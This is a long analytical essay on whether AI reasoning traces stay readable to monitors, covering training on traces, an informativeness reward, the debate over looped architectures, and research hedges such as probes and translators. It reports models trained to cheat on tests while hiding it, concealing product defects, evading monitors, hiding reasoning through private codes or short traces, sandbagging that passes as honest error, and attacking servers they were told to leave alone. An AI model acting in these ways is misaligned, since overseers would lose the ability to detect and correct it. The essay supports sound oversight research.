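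*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report four indicators and give outsiders access to reasoning traces. Two indicators measure how natural the language of a trace is and how faithfully the trace reflects the model's reasoning. The other two measure how much a monitor detects and how much the trace helps it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four indicators, but that each had been reported by at least one leading developer. It would therefore be hard for developers to argue that any one of them is impossible to disclose.

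These indicators could look good even as a new design made the trace less necessary. To address this, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes that companies measure what their models can do without a trace, then estimate how much a change in architecture or training raises that ability relative to the model's overall ability. Third parties would verify the reports. A change that mainly raised the ability to work without a trace would be a warning sign, whereas one that raised both equally would be ordinary progress.

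The Frontier Model Forum's norms address much of this. Besides restraint about architecture, the Forum wants developers to publish evaluations, to avoid training traces to "look nice", and to treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms and data. But the norms on training and architecture both begin with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Its example of a change worth rejecting is an easy case, in which a model becomes slightly more capable and its trace much less legible. The document doesn't tell developers what to do about a design that makes a model much more capable and its trace somewhat less necessary. This question soon became practical. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September 2026 safety researchers were saying OpenAI's Astra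 model reasoned less in visible text.

The Forum also declines to recommend publishing raw traces. If the public could read them, an embarrassing trace would become a scandal, and developers would be tempted to train their models to produce respectable-looking traces. Korbak and colleagues shared this worry and made no recommendation either way. Giving a few outside auditors confidential access looks like a better compromise, since they could check the traces without giving developers much reason to do this.

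### Accidental breaches

Even companies that wanted to follow the rule against training on traces found it difficult. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Redwood Research reviewed Anthropic's disclosures about its Claude models. A technical error had exposed traces to the scoring process in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of training. Traces had also been open to scoring in the older Opus 4, seemingly because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

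Redwood estimates that building a process to catch such errors fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring program receives. If 8 percent are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000, so a reader who knew what to look for would almost certainly have found the error. For an error that affects 0.01 percent of episodes, the same check would succeed only about 1 percent of the time. An automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the score changes would do better on rare errors.

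Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable traces when it argued that its models were safe. Redwood thinks the company took more care over the parts its plan depended on more.

In the same piece, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces out of training. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that scoring programs had seen the traces of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It disclosed this in May 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, said it couldn't rule out effects that were harder to measure, and kept its policy.

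OpenAI had shared a draft with Redwood, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood judged that this removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

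The rest of the concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the scoring program penalized it only then. The model could learn to leave out what researchers most want to see without changing its overall monitorability score. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, scoring programs received the trace in 1.5 percent of attempts, so such a penalty would affect about 1 attempt in 67,000. The review's figure is ten times too high, which weakens the point a little. Redwood argues that training runs are now so large that even a tiny fraction of one might exceed the training in almost any published experiment on concealment. It estimated about a 3 percent chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind.

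Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this rule. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of old ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out of reasoning traces. Spillover from training on answers may also matter more than the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's do, mainly because of indirect pressure.

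### The case against a fixed norm

A strict rule against training on reasoning traces would also forbid training that might make models safer. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could substantially improve its alignment, and they can imagine a developer reasonably accepting a small loss of monitorability in exchange. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same allowance.

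A different objection is that training could make the traces more informative. The obvious way is to reward the model whenever a monitor reads its trace correctly. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in work from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and found no reliable improvement. Penalizing the model when the monitor was accurate reliably made the traces less informative. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong signal may give the model too little guidance on how to change its trace. This kind of training also requires developers to know in advance which kinds of misbehavior to label.

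Their own method, from October 2026, uses no monitor and no labels. It rewards a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. For each prompt x, the model produces n traces z₁ to zₙ, each with its own output o₁ to oₙ. Attempt i then earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) × Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an output and |o_i| is the output's length. The bracket compares how likely the output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all the traces for the same prompt. A bland trace that could come before any answer scores about zero. If a model is about to cheat, a trace that gives this away makes the cheating output much more likely than the other traces do, and so it scores well. Averaged over many attempts, this estimates the mutual information between trace and output given the prompt,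 a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also penalize the model if the outputs that follow a given trace change much during training. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward with a private code, for example by starting its trace with "Well" whenever it was about to cheat.

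They tried the method on three models whose traces they had deliberately damaged:

- They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write shorter traces, which lowered its monitorability on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 percent of this loss and kept 80 percent of the savings in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24 percent.
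- They trained a small coding model to cheat on tests while hiding this from a monitor. It cheated in 86 percent of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheats. After the new training it cheated in 27 percent, and the monitor caught 37 percent of those. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent.
- They trained GPT-OSS-120B on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and then described a monitor. The new training cut its false denials from 56 to 25 percent of cases with a defect, and the share of these denials that a monitor caught rose from 40 to 93 percent.

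In the coding experiment, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of attempts to about 17 percent, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Without the private-code safeguard, the model cheated less and the monitor caught more of the cheating, but the monitor also raised false alarms on 20 percent of honest attempts, and the model properly solved fewer than half as many problems.

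Much of the gain came because the coding model mostly started writing traces that led to correct programs, rather than simply confessing to its cheats. This is welcome, but it means the method can change how a model behaves as well as make its thinking visible, so a developer who used it would need to test the model again.

The method also helped undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from a partial trace whether a small model would respond safely. One monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 61 to 70 percent on the set with the largest gain and from 64 to 67 percent on the set with the smallest. On a set of ethical questions, however, traces roughly doubled in length, and a smaller share of their text affected the answer.

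Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the gains extend to stronger models with naturally occurring problems or would survive later training and pressure to evade a monitor. However, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a separate paper from the same month, tested three other training methods, one of which did use rewards from a monitor, and monitorability generally improved there too. The size of the gain varied with the method, model and monitor, and the paper's two measures of monitorability sometimes led to different conclusions.

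These results count against the rule "never train on traces" but hardly against the narrower rule "never reward a trace for looking harmless". The narrower rule is harder to check. A program can check the strict rule by scanning for traces that reached the scoring process, whereas a person has to judge whether a particular reward conflicts with the rest of the training. A developer could keep the strict rule but allow one exception for a separate stage that trains traces to be informative. The developer would publish a description of that stage and test monitorability before and after it. Anwar and colleagues propose such a stage as an addition to current protections.

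### Testing a shaping action

Before relying on a shaping action, planners should ask who must comply, what those parties would give up by complying, whether anyone would notice a violation, and what ways around the action would remain. The answers differ quite a lot among the main candidates.

| Shaping action | Who must comply | Cost | Would anyone see a breach? | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
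| Don't train on traces | Every team that builds training tasks | Weeks of checking, and some useful training forgone | The developer, if it scans for breaches; outsiders only if it tells them | More reinforcement learning, most indirect pressure, new architectures |
| Avoid opaque architectures | Every leading developer | Possibly a large loss of capability | Outsiders mostly have to guess from what models can do without a trace | All those that affect ordinary transformers |
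| Publish evaluations and disclosures | Developers, with outsiders to verify | Staff time and some trade secrets | Yes, when a report is missing; less easily when it is misleading | All, unless the results change what developers do |
| Train traces to be informative | Any single developer | An extra stage of training, and often longer traces | Monitorability tests would show whether it had worked | New architectures, and possibly later training that undoes it |

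A developer that keeps its models' reasoning traces out of training benefits even if no other company does, because it can still monitor its own models. But a company that gives up a better but opaque architecture on its own falls behind, and the leading models become opaque anyway. A norm against such architectures therefore needs either an agreement between rivals or a government to enforce it, and both would need a way to find out which architectures companies are using.

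The pressure to defect grows with the cost of a shaping action. In a safety plan, Hobbhahn was willing to double the cost of normal uses to keep reasoning readable, but a company's customers may not agree. A few person-weeks of checking is a small burden by comparison, yet two leading developers still failed to do it in time. Even shaping actions that take little effort need someone responsible for carrying them out.

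The norm against training on traces does worst on visibility. Redwood follows this subject closely, yet it praised OpenAI for a record that OpenAI later found to be wrong. Outsiders learned about both companies' breaches only because the companies chose to report them. Requiring companies to scan every training run and have an outside auditor review the results would make the norm much stronger.

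Even perfect compliance with all four actions would leave open one more route to unreadable reasoning. Ordinary transformers are getting better at reasoning within their fixed number of layers, so they need reasoning traces for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to the underlying model getting better at predicting text, which is what developers are trying to achieve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Publication would provide a signpost, but blocking the route would require developers to stop building better base models, a far bigger sacrifice than the Frontier Model Forum's norms involve. Until someone finds a less drastic way to block it, planners should put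 their effort into hedging against it.

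## What happened to readable reasoning in 2026

At the start of 2026, the effort to keep AI reasoning readable seemed to be going well. OpenAI had a policy of not scoring reasoning traces in training, and its tests had found little sign that traces were getting worse. By December, OpenAI and AISI were both reporting that newer models were harder to monitor, mostly for reasons that a rule against training on traces doesn't address.

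### Two reassuring studies

For *Monitoring Monitorability*, released in December 2025, OpenAI's researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. In each, a model does a task, and a second model acts as a monitor. It reads the first model's trace and answers a question about what that model did. The researchers used three types of question:

- They add something to the task, such as a hint, and ask whether it influenced the model's answer.
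- They set a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as one that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- They set a task where they can check the model's conduct independently, such as whether it cheated on a programming problem, and ask the monitor to predict the result.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

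OpenAI tracked this monitorability score through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. The score rose in the early steps and then hardly changed. OpenAI cautioned that it had only tested two runs, and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

Less comfortingly, the same work found that, at equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen without being written down. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computing power or sacrifices a little ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The finding came from a family of models whose pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) spanned a hundredfold range of computing power. Each model was trained only once, so some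 of the differences may be noise, but this finding matched the rest of the year better than the result about reinforcement learning did.

The second study, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026), measured controllability. Researchers added an instruction about the trace to each of more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't keep a plan out of its trace either.

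None of the 13 models in the study followed these instructions more than 15.4 percent of the time, and the worst followed them 0.1 percent of the time. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more training reduced controllability. In one small open-weight model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

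OpenAI admitted that it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low, so it promised to publish the score in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. This was a good signpost in RAND's sense, and OpenAI set it up before the trouble started. But OpenAI didn't say how high the score would have to go before it would act differently.

### The argument over Astra's design

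In early September, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was a looped transformer. The news came at a bad time because several of OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that reading the models' traces had been one of the only ways to piece together what happened.

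Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Awkwardly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that warned about such designs. That paper asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin pointed out.

Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means the number of sequential steps a model can take before it has to write something down. He agreed that trace monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture.

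If the figure is right, it answers much of Adler's charge. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice has the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer model, so there is no obvious reason it would be harder to monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September post on the forum LessWrong, accepts this argument and lists the remaining concerns.

One worry is that the number of loops may be easy to increase, which could tempt developers to do so. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra could run with many more loops and OpenAI had set the number low. Ordinary models don't create this temptation, because making one deeper means training a new model. Another worry is that OpenAI's rivals might go further even if OpenAI didn't, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project,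 said in reply to Pachocki.

Geoffrey Irving of AISI made a more technical objection. He had been asking experts in circuit complexity, the mathematics of what a computation of limited depth can do, whether limiting depth offers much protection. They agreed that the limit has to be very low to achieve much.

An estimate in the LessWrong post suggests that a factor of two may be a lot. In experiments on open-weight models, multiplying the number of layers by about 1.3 doubled the length of the problems a model could solve without writing anything down. Doubling the layers would then multiply that length by about six, since 1.3^2.64 ≈ 2 and 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2. The researchers weren't very confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Still, a model could gain a good deal of hidden reasoning while staying within Pachocki's limit.

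How far companies will push this design depends on how much computing power it saves, and estimates differ widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Raschka, who writes books about how to build language models, describes a September 2026 paper that compared the two designs more strictly, matching their computation per token, size and memory needs. That paper found a saving of roughly 7 to 18 percent in training. Companies might agree to forgo a saving of 7 percent, but probably not one of 90 percent. Existing looped models also suggest that the savings run out early. Nanbeige, a small open-weight model, loops twice because its developers found that a third pass wasn't worth the extra computation.

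Adler's red line is hard to locate because the Frontier Model Forum's norm on architecture contains no number. OpenAI could therefore break the norm's spirit without clearly breaking its terms. An auditor with access to the model could check compliance with a limit on depth between written tokens. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

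### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists, among the most important facts about the launch, that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details and includes results from AISI.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
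| Controllability, in OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, in AISI's test | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of math problems solved without written work, in AISI's test | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI's figures cover only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens and aren't directly comparable with the scores from March. But they do show that the rise began before Astra. Sol's controllability was already more than nine times that of GPT-5.5.

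In one example from the card, testers told three models to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout their traces while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing the request and then didn't comply, while Astra complied from the first letter. In another, testers asked a trivia question but told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer.

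The last row of the table shows how much a model can work out before it writes anything. AISI gave models math competition problems and made them answer immediately. The figure in minutes is how long a strong student would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

OpenAI used the evaluations from 2025 to test monitorability itself, which neither earlier measure tests directly. Astra's traces were less informative to a monitor than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, and sometimes almost nothing. Among traces of equal length, the gap mostly closed for the longer ones but remained on two evaluations. In one of these, a patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers to health questions, while the trace gave reasons that seemed independent of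 that opinion. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra more often acknowledged in its answers what had influenced it. OpenAI and AISI also found that recent models told to evade a monitor succeeded more often than earlier models had.

OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant scoring of traces had caused any of this, and quite confident that Astra's architecture hadn't caused the rise in controllability, but it had no full explanation. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas it had fallen in the small model from the March study, so one of the spring's most reassuring findings did not hold for Astra.

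Raschka urges caution about blaming the loops for Astra's shorter traces. OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed that Astra has loops, although Raschka thinks it very likely does. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so its traces get shorter whatever its design. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller sibling of Sol, needs about 80 percent more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody was alarmed that Sol wrote less. Raschka thinks Astra's traces may likewise be shorter because the model is more capable.

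Raschka's explanation is a good defense of looped transformers, but it offers little reassurance about monitoring. An overseer has less to read when traces are shorter and less informative, whether the cause is a new architecture or a smarter model. If anything, Raschka's explanation is more worrying for a planner than the architectural one, since no norm will stop companies from making their models smarter.

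OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests suggested that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of Sol's. However, the monitor judged the models by their traces, so a model whose traces revealed less would probably have received fewer flags even if it had behaved just as badly.

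Other evidence doesn't have this weakness. OpenAI placed an off-limits server beside some extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether the models attacked it. Sol did in 55 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. Astra is probably better behaved, but it's harder to tell by how much than it would be if its traces were as readable as Sol's. Few safety plans mention this drawback of losing readable reasoning. Developers use traces both to catch misbehavior and to find out whether their other safety work is succeeding.

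### Explanations in November and December

In November, OpenAI published a study, co-written by Pachocki, of what affects monitorability over a model's life. The researchers examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models. They tracked two stand-ins for monitorability: controllability and the ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace.

The observed link between better pretraining and a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps makes sense. Textbooks often state a result before deriving it, and a model can predict the result only by working it out first. The model can also use what it learns this way when nobody wants it to reason silently. Some architecture changes had a similar effect, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could raise controllability.

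OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect, but concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more intelligent. In a December post, draganover collects more evidence for the link with pretraining and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond trace monitoring.

The study also helps clarify the September dispute. OpenAI said then that architecture didn't explain Astra's controllability, but it didn't say the same about unwritten reasoning, which some architectures do improve. So the trend might exist without loops, as Pachocki argued, and loops might still make it worse, as his critics argued. The study's summary doesn't separate the two effects for Astra, and outsiders can't do so without knowing its design.

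AISI's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), followed on December 2. AISI summarizes it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May, *Loss of Oversight* had predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. AISI had since tracked those foundations in its tests of new models and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

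凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning. No model AISI had tested before it got beyond about six minutes. The 40-minute figure is somewhat higher than AISI's September estimate of 30.9 minutes, but both show a large jump, by a factor of between six and nine.

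AISI also confirmed that recent models are better at leaving things out of their reasoning traces when asked, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were told to leave things out, and 凤凰网 notes that the report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

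AISI tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The decline wasn't limited to Astra, so a mistake in one company's training is a less likely explanation.

### Weakened or failed?

Whether the premise has failed depends on how planners worded it. If they wrote that advanced models will go on reasoning in text people can read, it still holds. AISI's testers could generally follow Astra's raw traces, although the style was more compressed than before and more phrases had no clear meaning.

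The stricter wording, that a monitor reading the traces would catch nine out of ten planted sabotage attempts, is much less well supported, and it now seems to combine two premises.

The premise has held up for sabotage that needs a lot of thought. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol hard mathematics problems to solve in secret while they worked on a programming task. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each problem. It solved some of them during the task, but a monitor with access to its trace and actions detected this every time. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

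Reasoning traces are no longer a reliable way to catch misbehavior that needs little thought. A monitor that also checks actions will catch many of these cases, since destructive acts tend to be visible. It will do worse on cases such as deliberately mediocre work, which looks the same as an honest mistake.

The boundary between the two is moving. In AISI's September figures, it rose from about 4 minutes of a student's work to about 31 in one model generation. Another increase by the same factor would take it past four hours. A single increase doesn't establish a trend, and minutes of competition mathematics don't translate neatly into minutes of plotting. Still, anyone whose plan relies on traces should state which side of this boundary its dangerous tasks are on, and recheck with every new model.

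A more pessimistic commentary on the system card, *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives very high odds that within a year trace monitoring won't be able to do what companies now use it for, and says there is no promising backup. OpenAI nearly agrees with the first claim. It wrote that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehavior. It also said it won't accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is, which is the same gap as in March.

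Overseers can still learn things from traces that they couldn't learn from actions. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found very little. But in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its trace that it might be in a test, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that its reassuring results weren't strong evidence either way. If Apollo had seen only a log of actions, it would have had much less reason to doubt those results.

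### What the rule against training on traces could do

The Astra case is an unusually informative test of a shaping action. OpenAI had a rule against training on traces and, as far as it can tell, mostly followed it with this model, but monitorability still fell. If the company had broken the rule, people would have blamed the breach and could easily have concluded that planners only needed stricter compliance.

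The rule doesn't stop companies from building models that need traces less, which they do whenever they improve pretraining. The separate norm about architecture covers only designs that people recognize as unusual. An ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would gain about as much hidden depth as one that loops twice, but it probably wouldn't cause a scandal.

Some shaping actions affect these routes, and a company can take them when it runs a model rather than when it trains one. It can make the model reason for longer, since much of Astra's deficit disappeared in longer traces. It can decline to offer a mode with no reasoning, and OpenAI has no plans to sell one for Astra. For sensitive work, it can accept the monitorability tax of using a smaller model that thinks for longer.

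A company can also question a model after it has finished a task. In the 2025 study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This gave monitors more information, especially about models that had reasoned only briefly. Most of that information came from the new reasoning traces rather than the replies, so the method works only while traces still reflect the model's actual reasoning. It takes little extra compute because a company needs to use it only when something looks suspicious.

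None of these actions stops the underlying trend, but they gain time. How much time depends on how fast the next few models improve at working without a written reasoning trace.

The rule may still have slowed the decline. Anwar and colleagues deliberately damaged a coding model by training it against a monitor, and its traces became far worse than anything OpenAI reported from Astra's ordinary behavior. If leading developers had spent 2025 rewarding traces for looking harmless, their own models' traces might have become that bad well before Astra.

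The pattern of Astra's failures supports the same conclusion. A model that had learned to write presentable traces should be hard to monitor even when it writes a lot, but Astra was hard to monitor mostly because it wrote little. Exceptions include the health questions and some programming tasks on which Astra described a forbidden workaround as a normal way of organizing code. These look more like the damage the rule is meant to prevent, and they could come from indirect pressure, which the rule doesn't fully block.

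This evidence is only suggestive. To measure what the rule achieved, researchers would need two leading models that differ only in whether their developers scored their traces heavily, and nobody has such a pair. The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest available cases, but they fall well short of that comparison. The exposure at OpenAI was small, and the company still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do harm. Comparing the two companies' models wouldn't settle the question either, because the companies differ in much more than how often they broke the rule.

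A developer could run the experiment on a modest scale by copying a partly trained model several times and finishing each copy's training with a different amount of pressure on the trace. If the copies differed greatly, the rule would be worth defending even as traces become less necessary. If they hardly differed, the effort companies put into compliance might do more good elsewhere. Either result would be more useful than tracking the falling scores for another year without knowing how much faster they might have fallen.

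## Designing hedging actions: research that survives a change in how AI is built

Overseers who lose readable reasoning traces will need other ways to find out what a model is doing, and some of these take years to develop. Hedging against that loss therefore mostly means starting research while the traces still work. The best research for this purpose is paradigm-robust, meaning it keeps much of its value even if developers change how they build advanced AI.

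### Planning for a world where the premise has failed

To find hedges, Dewar and colleagues imagine a world in which an assumption has already failed and make a new plan for it. For Army 21, RAND researchers sketched four such worlds, two technological and two political, and participants in a three-day workshop filled in the details.

The description needs only enough detail to make the failure vivid. Suppose American long-range weapons had stopped working. Engineers trying to restore them would need to know which technology had defeated them, but officers rewriting the Army's doctrine could mostly ignore that and think about how to fight without those weapons.

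There are usually several reasonable responses to a given world, and planners don't have to agree on the best one. They can list the main actions each response would require and look for hedges in all the lists.

Dewar and colleagues suggest three to six worlds, based on experience in business. More than six become unwieldy, and fewer than three suggest that the planners lack creativity. They allow two if planners must justify each world rigorously, or a dozen if planners only want to explore. Because they take failures one at a time, M failures need only M worlds, instead of the 2^M − 1 needed to cover every combination. If that is still too many, planners can start with the failures that carry the most risk for the least planning work and leave the rest for the next planning cycle.

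### Two worlds without readable reasoning

Imagine it is 2028 and the leading models reason mostly in numbers rather than words. A company discovers that one of its AI agents has been copying customer data to an outside server. The agent's log contains a dozen lines of English and several thousand lists of numbers. Nobody knows whether the agent was following an instruction, making a mistake or hiding something.

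Small research models already reason like this. An ordinary model picks a token, writes it down and reads it back as its next input. A "continuous thought" model skips the writing and, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) explains, uses its internal state directly as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form. For a prompt x, the model computes

h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t), then e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

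where h_t is the internal state after step t, F is the transformer, and g either leaves the state as it is or applies a learned adjustment. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to writing text and gives its answer. Developers have a good reason to want this. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so it carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an internal state is a list of thousands of numbers.

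Researchers often call such reasoning "neuralese", and some of them dread it. When the first report about Astra's design appeared, Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

The company in 2028 would want tools that detect deception in internal states, a translator that turns those states into English, a model trained to report its own misconduct, and records complete enough to rerun the episode. It could buy more storage within a week, but the research would take several years.

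Some of the work also has to be done while models still write their reasoning down. To train and check a translator, researchers need examples where they already know what the reasoning was, and these are easiest to collect from such models. Saving internal states alongside readable traces is therefore a hedge in RAND's strictest sense, because it may be impossible later.

In the other world, the most advanced AI isn't a language model. It might learn continually from experience, as an animal does, and pick up language late or not at all. Schulz mentions AlphaZero, a game-playing program that leaves no written reasoning to monitor. Schulz's safety plan relies on future AI using language, working through problems in more than one pass, and producing something that people can read or translate. If a fundamentally different kind of AI replaced language models, Schulz writes, the whole approach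 would become irrelevant. Such a change may not be remote, since ordinary chatbots led the field for only about two years before reasoning models replaced them.

Companies in this world would need to test the AI's behavior, limit what it could do, and understand what goals it was likely to learn. Many of today's behavioral tests would still work, because they depend only on what the AI does. Understanding its goals would take the longest, so that work should start first.

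RAND recommends using more than two worlds. Planners could add a third, in which reasoning traces stay in perfect English but leave out anything incriminating. The hedges for it would be much the same as those for latent reasoning.

### Reading internal states

The simplest tool for reading a model's internal states is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to estimate, for example, whether it is cheating. Researchers train probes on labeled examples, and companies can afford to run them constantly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating for reward and that probes detect this signal in real time.

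Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But Taylor and colleagues also found in their May report that companies were starting to use simple probes in production. They called such tools a promising backstop, though not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

Probes can also work on latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) summarizes a study by Ramjee (2026) of a continuous-thought model with a planted backdoor. Probes detected the model's misaligned reasoning even when its output looked fine. This is encouraging, but researchers who plant a backdoor know what to look for, and anyone investigating the imaginary company's agent would not. A probe trained on one kind of misconduct may also miss another.

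Looped transformers are easier to inspect than one might expect. In an ordinary transformer, researchers can only approximate which token a middle layer would predict, because the model never learned to produce words from that layer. In a looped transformer, every pass ends at the same point in the network as the final pass, so researchers can use the model's own output stage to see which token it would output after each pass.

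Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) did this for eight small models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six of them, 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in an answer were already settled after the first pass. In the seventh, nearly all were settled by the second pass. Only Huginn, a model that can loop many times, settled its tokens gradually, taking between eight and eleven of its 16 passes to reach 90 percent. Harder math problems didn't noticeably change how the models used their passes.

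If the same holds for leading models, their loops may contain less hidden deliberation than critics fear. However, the largest model in the study had only 3.5 billion parameters, and an overseer who knows when a model settles on a word still doesn't know why it chose that word. Olszowiec and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to find a hidden chain of thought in Huginn. One found no clear chain, and a method from another worked for only about two passes. The caution in the title of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* applies to this whole line of work.

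### Translating internal states into English

A probe answers one question that researchers thought of in advance. A translator could also reveal things that nobody had thought to ask about. The best-developed example is Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a method that uses three copies of a model:

1. Researchers freeze one copy and record its internal states.
2. A second copy turns each state into a written explanation.
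3. A third copy tries to rebuild the original state from the explanation alone.
4. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt state is close to the original.

Anthropic used this method to look for suspicions that its models hadn't written down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16 percent of the time the explanations showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested. Claude never said so, so a monitor that read only the traces would have missed all of these suspicions. The figure was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and below 1 percent in real conversations.

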